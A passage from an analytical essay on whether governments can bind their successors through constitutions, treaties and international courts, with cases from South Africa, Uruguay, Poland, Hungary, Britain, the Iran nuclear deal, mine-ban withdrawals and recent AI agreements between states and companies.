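The line also leaves out groups that will never win an election. The German speakers of South Tyrol became part of Italy after the First World War, and Mussolini tried to assimilate them. In 1946 Italy promised them equality and autonomy in an agreement with Austria, which later took a complaint on their behalf to the United Nations. Language rights are a policy, but a small minority in a large country cannot protect them by voting. Ginsburg thinks the minority treaties of the new states created after 1918 worked in a similar way, by making minorities less likely to resist the new governments. A majority that accepts such a limit gets a settlement in return, and its successors benefit from the settlement as well as being bound by the limit.

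### Property rights

A government that can seize an opponent's house or a newspaper's presses can win elections without tampering with the vote. A rule against arbitrary seizure therefore helps keep elections free. A rule that shields the existing distribution of wealth from any elected majority is much harder to defend, especially in a country like South Africa, where the law had barred black people from owning most of the land.

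South Africa's constitution allows the state to take property only under a law that applies generally, and it forbids arbitrary deprivation. The same clause treats land reform as a public interest and lets the courts set compensation below the market price, so Hirschl's report that the white government's party won the argument over property conclusively seems too strong. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment won 204 votes to 145 in the National Assembly but needed 267. By then the constraint had held for twenty-five years, although the ANC had won every national election in that time.

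In this case, the line between legitimate and illegitimate constraints falls within a single clause. The ban on arbitrary seizure protects political opponents, but the two-thirds rule also protects landowners from a general, compensated reform that most voters might want. Judges have to decide which group a particular law threatens.

### Amnesties

Outgoing soldiers often want a promise that nobody will prosecute them. An amnesty is a policy and benefits very few people, so under the proposed line it has no claim to bind anyone. But if the soldiers would keep power or seize it again without an amnesty, there may be no later majority for it to bind.

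Uruguay accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights soon after military rule ended. In December 1986, when many politicians feared that officers would defy Uruguay's courts, parliament passed an amnesty for the military and police. Voters upheld it in 1989 and declined to annul it in 2009. In 2011 the Inter-American Court ruled in the Gelman case that the amnesty violated the American Convention on Human Rights, and that the two votes made no difference. A safeguard that suits a new democracy afraid of its army thus overrode voters who had chosen to keep a bargain with that army.

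The judges had a good argument, because the victims and their families were a small minority and it is doubtful that a majority has the right to forgive injuries done to other people. But the voters had considered a painful question twice and reached an answer, which makes them look very much like Waldron's sober citizens.

An amnesty that secures a transition is also most justified while the danger lasts. In 1989 a voter could reasonably fear another coup, but by 2009 that fear was much weaker. The distinction between elections and policy doesn't reflect this change, because it classifies constraints by subject, regardless of how long they have been in force.

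### What permanence adds

Most constraints described so far make change slow or difficult but still possible. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, whom Ginsburg cites, argue that repealing an entrenched law should take the same majority as passing it. The European Convention roughly meets that standard in countries where a simple majority in parliament can both ratify a treaty and leave it. A permanent constraint cannot meet it, because no majority is large enough to repeal the constraint.

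Permanence also undermines Madison's reply to Jefferson, because people's failure to repeal a law is evidence of consent only if they could have repealed it. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Twenty years later, as Ginsburg recounts, the International Court of Justice held that the treaty still bound democratic Hungary and Slovakia, although no free electorate had approved it and its economic purpose had gone. The two countries could still change the treaty by agreement, which they could not have done if it had been permanent.

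The risk that a rule will become harmful also grows the longer it lasts. Ginsburg draws on the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who treats states as making treaties in a world of unpredictable shocks and finds that they may prefer short agreements for that reason. Suppose a rule has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming seriously harmful because circumstances have changed. The chance that this has happened is about 32 per cent after Jefferson's nineteen years and 87 per cent after a century.

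Some rules are harmful from the start, even though their makers are sincere. Early in 1861, the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment by two-thirds of each house. It would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped this concession would prevent a civil war, much as governments grant amnesties to secure peace. The war began before enough states had ratified the amendment.

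A permanent ban on abolishing elections is far easier to defend, because once a country gives up elections, its citizens cannot vote to restore them. But somebody has to interpret the ban, and its permanence makes that interpreter very powerful. Courts in many countries now strike down constitutional amendments, and *Judicial self empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2025) attributes the spread of this power mostly to judges who claimed it for themselves. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that parliament could not alter the "basic structure" of the constitution, a phrase the constitution does not contain. The court has since used this doctrine to protect free elections, but the doctrine also lets judges decide what else is basic.

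Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but the whole document lapses under its final article if the German people freely adopt another. Lawyers disagree about the scope of that article. At the least, it gives voters a recourse if the judges who enforce the permanent clauses abuse them.

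## What happens when the constrained successor takes office

The lock-in argument assumes that an outside body can reduce the harm done by a hostile successor who controls the police, the budget and the foreign ministry. Governments have escaped external enforcement in five main ways: leaving the treaty, disobeying rulings, filling courts with allies, reinterpreting what they promised, and withholding money or cooperation.

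### Five ways to escape

The simplest way for a successor to escape the constraint is to leave the treaty. In September 2012 Hugo Chávez's government gave a year's notice that Venezuela was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights. Chávez died before the year was up, and his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, did not withdraw the notice. When security forces cracked down on mass protests in 2014, the victims could no longer take their cases to the Inter-American Court.

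Russia openly disobeyed the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, but the European Convention on Human Rights still bound it until September. In June Russia passed a law under which its authorities would not carry out any of the court's judgments that took effect after 15 March.

A government can put allies on the domestic courts that have to apply Strasbourg's rulings more easily than it can replace the judges in Strasbourg. Poland's government did this after the October 2015 election. Shortly before the election, the outgoing parliament had chosen five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that would fall vacant only after the new parliament met. The Law and Justice party won, and its ally the president refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament then chose five judges of its own. The Tribunal ruled that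 three of the original appointments were valid and two were not, but the government ignored the ruling. The old majority had tried to bind its successor by filling two seats it had no right to fill, and this gave the new majority an excuse to take all five.

The remade Tribunal then reinterpreted the Convention. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court held that a Tribunal panel that included one of the disputed judges was not a lawful tribunal. That November the Tribunal responded that applying the Convention's right to a fair trial to the Tribunal was incompatible with Poland's constitution. Poland stayed in the treaty and said it was obeying its own constitution.

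Withholding money works best for a large contributor. In 2014, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegates' voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its share of the Council's budget in 2017. The Assembly restored the voting rights in June 2019, although Russia still controlled Crimea, and Russia resumed its payments.

### Why governments obey at all

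Governments comply surprisingly often, given how easy these methods are. They usually comply because someone at home, or someone with money, uses the ruling against them.

Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten tested this in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), a study of gay and transgender rights in Europe. They found that a Strasbourg judgment against one country made other countries more likely to change their own laws. The effect was especially large where the public was hostile to sexual minorities, but only if national judges could use the precedent to strike down a law or the government did not oppose the change.

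Simmons reached a similar conclusion about UN treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Ratification improved governments' conduct most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People need the treaties less in a stable democracy and have little chance of using them in a stable dictatorship.

Poland shows how control of funding can strengthen a court's enforcement. In October 2021 the European Union's court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day until it suspended a new chamber for disciplining judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the fines from its EU funds and also withheld pandemic recovery money. The funding pressure won a partial retreat: parliament abolished the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with one that critics thought little better. Much of the further change came from the election of October 2023, when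 voters removed the Law and Justice government. The Commission released most of the money only after that. A successor who captures a court can also bind the next government. The judges whom Law and Justice had appointed stayed in their posts, and presidents allied to the party blocked attempts to undo its changes.

A domestic rival can enforce an international court's ruling long after the country has left the court. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC) in March 2019, while the court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The ICC kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed before then, and in March 2025 the Philippine police arrested Duterte on its warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague. By that time his family had fallen out bitterly with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and without that quarrel the warrant might have had no effect.

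### The successor the lock was built for

The judges, reporters and opposition parties who make a ruling effective are the first people a dictator silences. The court is therefore likely to be least useful against the most dangerous successor, who is the main reason for having it.

Greece is the clearest case, because the colonels who seized power there in April 1967 set up the kind of regime the founders of the Convention had feared. Greece had not accepted individual petition, so its prisoners could not complain to Strasbourg. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained instead, although all four had opposed a mandatory court in 1950. The European Commission of Human Rights concluded that the regime practised torture. On 12 December 1969, when other governments were about to vote on suspending Greece from the Council of Europe, its foreign minister announced that it was leaving.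 The complaint embarrassed the colonels and probably encouraged their opponents, but it did not remove them from power. They ruled until July 1974 and fell after provoking a disaster in Cyprus.

The earlier arithmetic for the entry threshold didn't show this difficulty because it used one figure, e, for the share of harm the enforcer prevents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new democracy fears two rivals.

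| Rival | Chance of taking power | Harm | Share the court prevents | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongman who keeps holding elections | 15% | 20 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Dictator | 5% | 100 | 5% | 0.25 |

The dictator accounts for more of the expected harm than the strongman (5 against 3), but six-sevenths of the reduction in harm comes from constraining the strongman. With a sovereignty cost of 4 and an 80 per cent chance that neither rival takes office, the government expects to lose 3.2 by joining. That exceeds the total reduction in harm of 1.75, so it stays out. It joined in the starting case, where the chance of a hostile successor was also 20 per cent. A government that thinks mainly about dictators may overrate what a court can do for it.

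The statistical evidence mostly fits this. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) studied repressive states that had ratified the main UN treaties on civil rights and torture, and found that ratification had no effect on the worst of them, even many years later. These treaties have no court, so the result may be too pessimistic for Europe. *How International Organizations Support Democratization* (Poast and Urpelainen, 2015) looked at international organisations more broadly and found that membership helped new democracies consolidate but did not prevent a return to authoritarian rule.

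In *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion* (2020), Anna Meyerrose found that new democracies were more likely to backslide if they belonged to organisations associated with promoting democracy. She argues that these organisations strengthen presidents and prime ministers at the expense of parliaments, and leave parties with fewer policies to disagree about. It is hard to know how much of the backsliding was caused by membership, since organisations often admit countries because they are fragile, and some of those would have declined anyway.

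Political rights and liberties have declined in several members of the Council of Europe. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on both, downgraded Türkiye to "not free" in 2018 and Hungary to "partly free" in 2019. Both countries stayed in the Convention throughout. The court may still have slowed their decline, but no one can observe what would have happened in either country without it.

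### Delay

A defender of the lock-in argument can reply that slowing a government down is enough if it then loses office. The ICC's one-year notice period for withdrawal offers some support for this.

The first five states to give formal notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court were South Africa, Burundi and the Gambia in 2016, the Philippines in 2018 and Hungary in 2025. Three of them never left. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government withdrew its notice. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election within weeks of giving notice, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal. Hungary's government also lost an election before the one-year notice period ended.

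South Africa, The Gambia and Burundi all had to serve a notice period before leaving the International Criminal Court, but the withdrawal was stopped only where a court or an election intervened during that time. A court ruled against South Africa's withdrawal, and an election brought in a new Gambian government that cancelled The Gambia's. The defeated Gambian president, Yahya Jammeh, conceded, rejected the result about a week later, and left in January 2017 when neighbouring states sent troops. In Burundi, the president kept power and the withdrawal took effect on schedule.

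A government can also choose when to give notice. If it does so at a random point in a four-year term, a one-year notice period runs past the next election one time in four, and a six-month period one time in eight. If it gives notice in its first month, its withdrawal takes effect long before the next election. Notice periods therefore work best against governments that decide to withdraw late in their term, and they do nothing against a government that has stopped holding elections.

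### Hungary and the International Criminal Court

Viktor Orbán signed the ICC's founding treaty in 1999, during his first term as prime minister, according to AP's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026). When he later tried to withdraw Hungary from the court, he was trying to undo his own commitment rather than a rival's.

His government had already tried other routes. *Hungarian Parliament has revoked country's withdrawal from International Criminal Court* notes that Hungary had ratified the court's treaty but never changed its own legislation to implement it. In April 2025 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu visited Budapest while under an ICC warrant, and Hungary did not arrest him. Orbán called the ICC a "political court", and parliament voted that spring to leave it. The exit was to take effect on 2 June 2026. In July 2025 the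 court's judges found that Hungary had broken its obligations.

The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in the election of 12 April 2026. It took office in May, and parliament repealed the withdrawal law that month by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions. The government revoked the notice before the deadline. If the treaty had required only six months' notice, as the European Convention does, Hungary would have left in early December 2025, four months before the election.

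The delay succeeded, but this case is weak evidence for lock-in. Magyar's bill argued that an international court should hold people accountable for the most serious crimes. Hungarians who feared Orbán's return feared corruption and packed courts, which are outside the ICC's jurisdiction. Membership could still create difficulties for the new government. *Hungarian lawmakers vote to stop Orban-initiated ICC exit*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Magyar had indicated Hungary would carry out warrants against anyone, including Netanyahu, whom he had invited to Budapest.

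### Why Hungary joined the European prosecutors

The second reversal, over the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), is a better test. The Office investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, such as grant fraud, and Orbán's government had refused to join it. Telex's *By 2026, Hungary and Denmark* (2025) quotes a member of the European Parliament from his party, Fidesz, who said that the opposition was begging for "foreign interference". 444's *Jövő nyárig megnyílik az Európai Ügyészség magyar irodája* (2026) reports a less flattering explanation from the Office's head, Laura Codruța Kövesi, who said that relations with Orbán's government soured once her investigations reached some politicians.

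In May 2025, while in opposition, Magyar promised that a Tisza government would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). Fidesz was then preparing for another two-thirds majority, according to Telex's *What Hungary joining the EPPO will mean for investigating EU fraud* (2026). Churchill had also called for an outside court while in opposition, but he never accepted its jurisdiction in office. Magyar applied within weeks of taking power. The European Commission approved the application on 10 July 2026, and Hungary became the 25th participating state on 2 August.

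Three motives are plausible: punishing the previous government, recovering EU money and constraining a later government. The evidence is strongest for the first. The Office will be able to investigate crimes committed in Hungary since 1 June 2021, almost five years before Orbán lost power. *Milestone for the Rule of Law* (2026), a statement by Daniel Freund, a German member of the European Parliament, says that Hungary's new government asked for the Office's power to cover this earlier period. A government that only wanted to constrain its successors would not need the power to investigate past crimes.

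Money also mattered, because the EU had suspended billions of euros in payments to Hungary over the rule of law. Telex's *Magyar to formally submit Hungary’s application* (2026) reports that when Magyar went to Brussels to submit the application, he took his finance and foreign ministers for talks on bringing EU funds home. But TVP World points out that joining the Office would not by itself release the money, which the EU had tied to a wider set of reforms. Joining probably helped to signal good faith.

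Hungarian ministers have said little in public about the third motive. They have talked about corruption, trust in institutions and EU funds. The closest statement to a lock-in argument came from the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, whom Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026) quotes as saying that Hungarians "will now have a safeguard in place". A 2024 draft resolution published by Hungary's parliament, the Országgyűlés, *Az Európai Ügyészséghez történő csatlakozásról*, also came close. It proposed joining to prevent systematic violations of the rule of law, but it also mentioned the payment of EU funds and the prosecution of fraud, and the government to be constrained was the one then in office.

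The timing also gives the lock-in argument little support, because Tisza applied just after a landslide victory, when it had the least reason to expect an early defeat. But even if ministers were planning for a later defeat, they would be unlikely to tell voters so just after winning an election.

They did have an unusually good reason to look abroad, because a party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament can change Hungary's constitution. Fidesz won that many in each of the four elections from 2010 to 2022, and Tisza did so in 2026. Orbán's government set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to resist foreign political interference and wrote it into the constitution. Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports that the new parliament deleted the provision on 15 June 2026 and abolished the office on 30 June, less than two and a half years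 after it opened. A future two-thirds Fidesz majority could likewise remove anything that Tisza writes into the constitution.

The motives also overlap, because Fidesz is both the previous government and a leading candidate to be the next one. Convicting its senior figures of fraud would punish past conduct and make the party less likely to return to power. On balance, punishing past fraud and securing the money are enough to explain Hungary's decision, and any constraint on a later government looks more like a welcome by-product.

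### How a later Hungarian government could escape

Leaving the European Public Prosecutor's Office will be harder than leaving a court. According to the Commission's account in *Hungary joins EU prosecutor's office, ending years outside anti-fraud framework* (The Brussels Times), Hungary's entry made the Office's founding regulation, previously an arrangement among willing states, part of the general body of EU law. The regulation has no exit clause, so a hostile government would probably have to either persuade the rest of the EU to change the law or leave the EU.

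The former justice minister Bence Tuzson, now in opposition, objects to this change. Portfolio's *Döntött a bizottság* (2026) reports that he fears it sets a precedent for extending arrangements to all states when only some had agreed to them. He also argues that the Office breaks up the unified powers of Hungary's prosecution service.

The other routes are more open. Világgazdaság's *Luxemburgban döntenének, Magyarországon nyomoznának* (2026) describes a bill on how to choose the prosecutors, which the government introduced in November 2026. One Hungarian prosecutor would sit in Luxembourg, and ten "delegated" prosecutors would run the investigations in Hungary. Neither Hungary's chief prosecutor nor any other superior there could instruct the ten delegated prosecutors in the Office's cases. Panels in Luxembourg would decide whether to bring charges.

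But a Hungarian committee of five would rank the applicants. The chief prosecutor would name two of its members and the justice minister one, so a government with an ally as chief prosecutor could control a majority. EU bodies would make the final appointments and could reject an obvious loyalist, but they could choose only from the people Hungary had put forward. The bill would also bar anyone who had held party office in the previous four years from the Luxembourg post, which should keep out politicians but not prosecutors who sympathise with them.

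The Office would also depend on Hungary for practical help. It would pay the delegated prosecutors, but they would work inside the chief prosecutor's organisation, which would supply the staff and pay the running costs the EU does not cover. They would bring cases before Hungarian judges. A future government could stay in the Office, obey every formal rule and still leave the prosecutors with too few investigators.

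No hostile government had tested these safeguards by December 2026, because the Office was not yet working in Hungary. It can start only on the twentieth day after the EU appoints Hungary's prosecutor in Luxembourg. On 1 December Portfolio reported that the bill had passed the committee stage and the full parliament might debate it that month. The bill would come into force on the 61st day after publication, and the chief prosecutor would then have 30 days to advertise the first posts. Kövesi expected the Hungarian office to open by the summer of 2027, more than a year after Magyar applied, so a government that wants to bind its successors this way cannot wait until its last months.

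### Britain's argument over leaving

In Britain, the party that may escape the constraint is an ordinary opposition party in an old democracy. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, requires her party's candidates to pledge support for leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, as Storey reports in *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR*. The party is also asking its sitting MPs to sign the pledge, according to PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026). Reform UK, which is further to the right, also wants to leave. Andy Burnham's Labour government does not, and in autumn 2026 the House of Commons rejected a Conservative motion to withdraw by 309 votes to 113. London Loves Business' *Labour rejects Tory bid to quit human rights convention over migrant deportations* describes a debate about deportation and plans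 to house 1,256 men at a disused military site.

The Conservatives complain that the Convention stops Britain from deporting many people who have arrived illegally. Their more basic objection is democratic, that judges have extended the Convention's meaning over the decades and British voters cannot reverse them by changing their own government. Waldron's point about sober citizens applies here, since people who disagree about deporting a foreign criminal with a family in Britain are not temporarily irrational.

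Defenders reply that immigration cases give a misleading picture of what the Convention does. Jewish News' *Why Britain's Jews cannot take human rights for granted* mentions that the families of the 97 people who died after a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 used human rights law to get fuller investigations into public authorities' failures. It also argues that a minority's protection should not depend on whether the public sympathises with it. The majority may well share some of this view, since YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?* found 46 per cent against leaving and 29 per cent in favour.

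In the petition *Write law that a referendum is required*, Lomas asked Parliament for a law that would force any future government to hold a referendum before leaving. A later Parliament could repeal that law by a simple majority, but it would at least make a government admit that it was avoiding a vote.

Other agreements probably do more to keep Britain in the Convention. The Northern Irish peace agreement of 1998 relies on it, and the trade agreement with the EU provides for police and judicial cooperation to end if Britain leaves the Convention. Leaving would also achieve less than its supporters expect unless Parliament repealed the Human Rights Act, under which British judges decide most of these cases. A determined government could both leave and repeal the Act, but it would have to deal with disputes over Northern Ireland, the EU agreement and the repeal at the same time.

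David Cameron, the former Conservative prime minister, has also argued for leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. Європейська правда's *Експрем'єр Британії вважає, що країна має вийти з Європейської конвенції* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that populism is such a problem partly because mainstream politicians have not done enough about illegal migration. If the Convention is one of the reasons they have failed, the court may be making it more likely that the kind of successor it is supposed to constrain will take office.

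The lock-in formula treats that chance, q, as fixed. In the starting case, q is 20 per cent for the new democracy. If joining the court raised it to just over 24 per cent, the extra danger would cancel the whole benefit of membership. Nobody knows whether the Convention has an effect that large, or whether voters who are angry about migration would be any less angry after Britain had left. If they were just as angry and a dangerous government took power anyway, Britain would face it without the court.

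## Arms control and the hawkish successor

Most proposals for AI enforcement concern weapons or the development of AI itself rather than human rights. The lock-in argument may not apply well to such agreements, because a government joins an arms treaty, unlike a human rights treaty, mainly for what other countries agree to do in return. A limit on missiles is usually worth accepting only if the other side limits its missiles too, and securing that limit is a good reason to sign even for a government that expects to stay in power forever.

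If one side breaks an arms limit, the other can rearm too. A government therefore has reason to fear a successor that would rearm or leave the agreement, and much of the harm would come from how foreign governments respond.

An arms limit can also leave a country less able to defend itself, which a human rights court rarely does. Suppose we add to the starting case for the entry threshold a 10 per cent chance that the limit leaves the country dangerously weak, a loss of 50. This raises the sovereignty cost from 4 to 9 and the threshold from 12 to 23 per cent.

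A clause that lets a threatened state leave would remove the extra 5, but a hawkish successor could also use it. If the clause cut the share of harm the treaty prevents from 30 to 10 per cent, the threshold would be 29 per cent. In this invented case, the exit clause makes the treaty safer for the country but less attractive to a government that fears a hawkish successor.

### Governments that feared an armed successor

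A few governments seem to have used security commitments to constrain rivals at home. In Argentina and Brazil, military rulers had run secret nuclear programmes. Elected governments later opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection agency. Officers in either country would then have found it harder to restart a weapons programme without the other noticing. The two governments also wanted foreign technology and better relations with each other, so the evidence that they meant to constrain their successors is only suggestive.

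South Africa's white government dismantled its six nuclear bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, as it prepared to negotiate an end to white rule. De Klerk said he made the decision because the Cold War threat had ended and the country needed to end its isolation. Some observers suspected that he did not want the ANC to inherit the bombs. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

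The clearest recent example is a United States law, passed by Congress in December 2023, that bars any president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Its supporters obviously had Donald Trump in mind, since he had repeatedly threatened the alliance and was running for president again. The motive therefore exists in security policy, but these legislators did not ask a foreign body to enforce the restriction.

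### The Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama's administration gave the agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an unusually weak legal form. It consisted of political commitments. TheBlaze's *State Department Says Iran Nuke Deal Never Signed* (2015) quotes a State Department official, Julia Frifield, who described it as "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and said that nobody had signed it.

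Frifield wrote that the agreement's success would depend on verification and on America's ability to restore sanctions, rather than on legal force. Both safeguards constrained Iran, but neither would hold a later American president to the agreement.

Obama's opponents had already pointed this out in March 2015, when 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. Spokane Public Radio's *47 GOP Senators Tell Iran They May Not Honor A Nuclear Deal* (2015) quotes their reminder that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay well beyond that, "perhaps decades". They wrote that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" a deal that Congress had not approved. The signers included potential presidential candidates, according to JTA's *Nuclear agreement could end when Obama leaves office, 47 senators threaten* (2015), so some of the senators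 were describing what they might do themselves.

Obama could not have bound his successor by treaty. The United States Senate approves treaties only by a two-thirds vote, as 47 senators reminded Iran in the letter reproduced in Iran Watch's *Forty-Seven GOP Senators Send Open Letter to the Iranian Leadership* (2015). Their opposition left Obama with at most 53 of the 67 votes he needed. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told a House committee that July that passing a treaty had become impossible. An ordinary law would have needed majorities in both chambers, which Republicans controlled. The agreement survived Congress that September only because 42 senators blocked a vote on a resolution against it.

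*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the United States left the Iran agreement partly because the administration had made it a political commitment and had not arranged for Congress's approval in advance. That is plausible, but a treaty might not have lasted either. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988. Presidents withdrew from the first in 2002 and the second in 2019 without asking the Senate. A treaty with Iran would probably have been slower and more embarrassing to leave, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop a president from withdrawing.

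The agreement also gave few Americans a stake in keeping it. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, so unlike Mexico's exporters under NAFTA, they had no business to lose. Boeing, which had a contract to sell Iran 80 aircraft, was an exception, but one manufacturer was not enough to protect the deal.

Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew from it on 8 May 2018. By then Mike Pompeo, who had received Frifield's letter as a congressman, was secretary of state. Al-Monitor's *Iran ups pressure on other countries to keep nuclear deal alive* (2018) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, complained about Pompeo's threats to punish countries that kept dealing with Iran. Zarif called the American exit "impulsive, unlawful and provocative". The United Nations Security Council had endorsed the agreement, so he had some basis for calling the exit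 unlawful, but the State Department had never accepted that the agreement itself was legally binding.

### What Iran would concede afterwards

The senators' letter did not prevent the agreement. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges before it received the main sanctions relief. It also stayed within the agreement's limits for about a year after Trump withdrew from it.

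When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the nuclear agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. American officials replied that no president could legally give one. According to press reports, Iran wanted to store its advanced centrifuges rather than destroy them, so that it could restart them quickly if the United States broke its word. The talks also ran into disputes over an investigation by inspectors and American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so it is hard to know how much the fear of another withdrawal contributed to their failure.

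That fear lowers the value of a deal. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 10 a year to Iran, the American president has one year left, and the deal is meant to run for nine years after that. If every later president is certain to keep it, the relief is worth 100 in total. If there is only an even chance that the deal survives the change of president, the relief has an expected value of 55, and Iran should be willing to give up correspondingly less. An opposition party can therefore weaken a government's negotiating position just by credibly threatening to leave the deal.

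This gives a government a reason to bind its successors even if it does not fear them, because it gets better terms now if it can make promises on their behalf. The motive resembles signalling, but here the outsiders need the commitment to last.

### The type-shift problem

The same difficulty would affect promises about AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States might obtain AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals, who might attack first to prevent this. It asks how the United States could reassure them that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

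In models of this kind of reassurance, each state usually has a "type", meaning how much it would want to exploit its advantage. A restrained state tries to prove its type by doing something an aggressive one would be unwilling to do. The type stays fixed in these models, but in practice new people take office and those in office can change their minds. So a promise that is credible from today's leaders may still fail, because foreign governments cannot rely on tomorrow's. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. They add that a government might become more aggressive because dominance was within reach.

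Suppose a rival is certain that the current American president is restrained, but thinks each election has a 20 per cent chance of producing an aggressive one. The chance that the next three elections all produce restrained presidents is then about 51 per cent. More evidence of the current president's sincerity cannot raise that figure.

Some signals survive a change of leader better than others. Spending money today shows at most what today's government wants, and even an aggressive government would spend it to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready. A public promise might bind a later government if breaking it damaged the country's reputation, but American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Trump's exit from the Iran agreement supports this, since he had told voters he would tear it up.

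A deposit looks more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if any later government broke the commitment. A successor who had never agreed with the promise would still lose the assets by breaking it. But Patell and Guest doubt that the deposit could be large enough, because the gains from overwhelming power might far exceed it. They call this the power-shift problem, and it would remain even if the same people governed forever. They also discuss making some actions technically impossible for any later government.

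Their conclusion is less bleak if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. The commitment might not need to be permanent either, because rivals may expect to catch up.

A government negotiating with a leader who may be succeeded by a hawk has reason to ask for constraints on successors as well as promises from the incumbent. The demand for a strict enforcer could therefore come from abroad, even if a country's own leaders feel no need to bind each other. Those leaders might still refuse, because their partner's future leaders could also be hawks. Iran, for example, changed presidents during its talks with the Biden administration, and the new president, Ebrahim Raisi, was more hostile to the West than his predecessor.

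### Leaving the mine ban

Five European countries have recently left the 1997 Ottawa Convention because they themselves changed their minds. The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which kill and maim civilians long after a war. Russia never joined, but members accept the ban whether or not their enemies do, so the convention works more like a human rights treaty than a missile agreement.

| Country | Joined | Parliamentary vote to leave | Exit took effect |
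| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland and Finland left the Convention without a hawkish rival first winning power. Donald Tusk was Poland's prime minister both when it ratified the Convention and when it left, and the National Coalition Party led Finland's government on both occasions. The threat from Russia had changed after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most political parties concluded that their country should leave.

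These cases are closer to type shift than to the lock-in argument, which assumes that the present government and its feared successor want different things. If a Polish government had made the exit rules much stricter in 2012, it would have constrained its own prime minister thirteen years later. It is also hard to see why the earlier judgment should have prevailed, since the majorities in 2025 were large and had new evidence about the danger.

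The Convention does include rules meant to stop states from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines. A member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons in full. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends.

The rule binds governments much as Ulysses bound himself, but they can foresee the temptation, so a state that fears war has a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as all five did. Ukraine joined in the same period as its neighbours but was already at war when it wanted to be free of the ban. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the Convention's operation, although the text does not provide for suspension, and several other members objected. The rule therefore restricts a country under attack more than one that only expects an attack, but it has not stopped Ukraine from claiming to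 be free of the ban.

### What governments have accepted on AI

Governments have not yet accepted anything on AI that resembles these treaties. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but agreeing to talk does not commit either side to any limits. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a meeting by November.

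The two presidents met again in China that November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, so a later president who disagreed would have no text to revoke.

Within the United States, the main new commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The companies agreed to four safeguards:

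- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unexpected behaviour
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

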